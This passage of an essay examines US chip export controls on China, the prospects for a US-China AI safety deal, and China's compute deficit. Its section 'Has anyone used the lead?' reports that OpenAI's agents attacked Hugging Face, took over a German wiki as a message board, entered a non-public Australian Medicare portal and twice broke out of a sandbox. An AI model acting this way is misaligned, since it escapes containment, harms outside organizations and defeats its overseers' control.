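Both sides relied on recollection and produced no documents. CSET's publications give some support to each. Hannas and colleagues warned in 2022 that hype about Chinese AI could start a needless arms race, and Toner had told a congressional commission in 2019 that heavy restrictions could backfire. But Khan and Flynn titled their 2020 paper *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*.

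### Could the two countries still make a deal?

An agreement on safety would be harder to reach if China saw American policy as an attempt to hold it back. *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025) names CSET as an early source of the idea that "choke point" technologies could be used to slow China. It claims that the resulting policy has blocked any international system for AI safety, because no such system can work without China. It also suggests that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

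Some Chinese reactions fit this account. China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's essay, in which he called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls. By Stan's summary, Beijing saw the essay as a Cold War script. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, held just as the White House published a plan whose opening line describes a race for "global dominance". According to Sacks, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

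Toner gave Wiblin several other reasons why the governments barely talked. Officials on both sides disagreed about what AGI was and whether it was coming. China knew that the Americans wanted talks more than it did, so it could suspend them and ask for something in return. American diplomats also remembered that Xi Jinping had agreed in 2015 that China would stop stealing companies' trade secrets, and that by most accounts it started again within months.

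The dates also do not clearly show that export controls disrupted talks between the United States and China. China broke off talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the chip rules came out. The two governments did discuss AI in Geneva in 2024, when the rules had been in force for well over a year. According to Toner, the United States sent some of its best AI experts and China sent specialists in dealing with Americans.

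Export controls might even help produce a deal, because a country can offer to lift them. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) proposed threatening trade restrictions to get China to agree to a mutual slowdown. He thought China would never sign an agreement that kept it permanently in second place. That is a problem for the many supporters of the controls who want both a lasting lead and a treaty.

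### How far behind is China?

Export controls have probably held China back a good deal. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. They wrote that export controls limit Huawei's best ways of catching up.

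One of those limits is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would then make about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia. If Huawei added smuggled memory equal to ten times its domestic supply, it would still make only about 11 percent as much.

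Some of this gap would exist even without the controls. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they could not have bought nearly as many chips, but they would have bought more than they have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

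Smugglers also get around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. The wide range also suggests that it would be hard to enforce a safety agreement by counting chips.

Critics predicted that the controls would push China to make its own chips, and China is trying to do so. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei postponed its plan to sell AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make. So Huawei has the captive market that investors worried about in 2022, but it cannot yet meet the demand. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim Tech Buzz China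 examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If that is true, Chinese companies can already train very large models without Nvidia, though fewer of them than they would like.

### Has anyone used the lead?

An American lead in compute does not make American models safer. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face at a time when Chinese laboratories had far fewer chips and American companies had more room to be careful than they would have had in a close race. According to Parrack, OpenAI's agents also took over a German software wiki around that time, used it as a message board, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents.

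The lead may still have been useful, because Amodei would have found it even harder to propose a slowdown if China had been level. But American companies might have been just as careless with a two-year lead, because they were competing with one another. The figures on Chinese chips cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Evidence that a company delayed a model for safety reasons, and felt able to because China was behind, would be much more informative.

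OpenAI slowed down that fall, though apparently because it had to. It paused training after its agents broke out of a sandbox for the second time, and at the end of September it canceled the release of a new model over safety concerns. Parrack sees such failures as a reason to go slower from the start, since they had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

Khan's 2021 list of options for officials had none for deciding when American companies should slow down, or for making them do it together.
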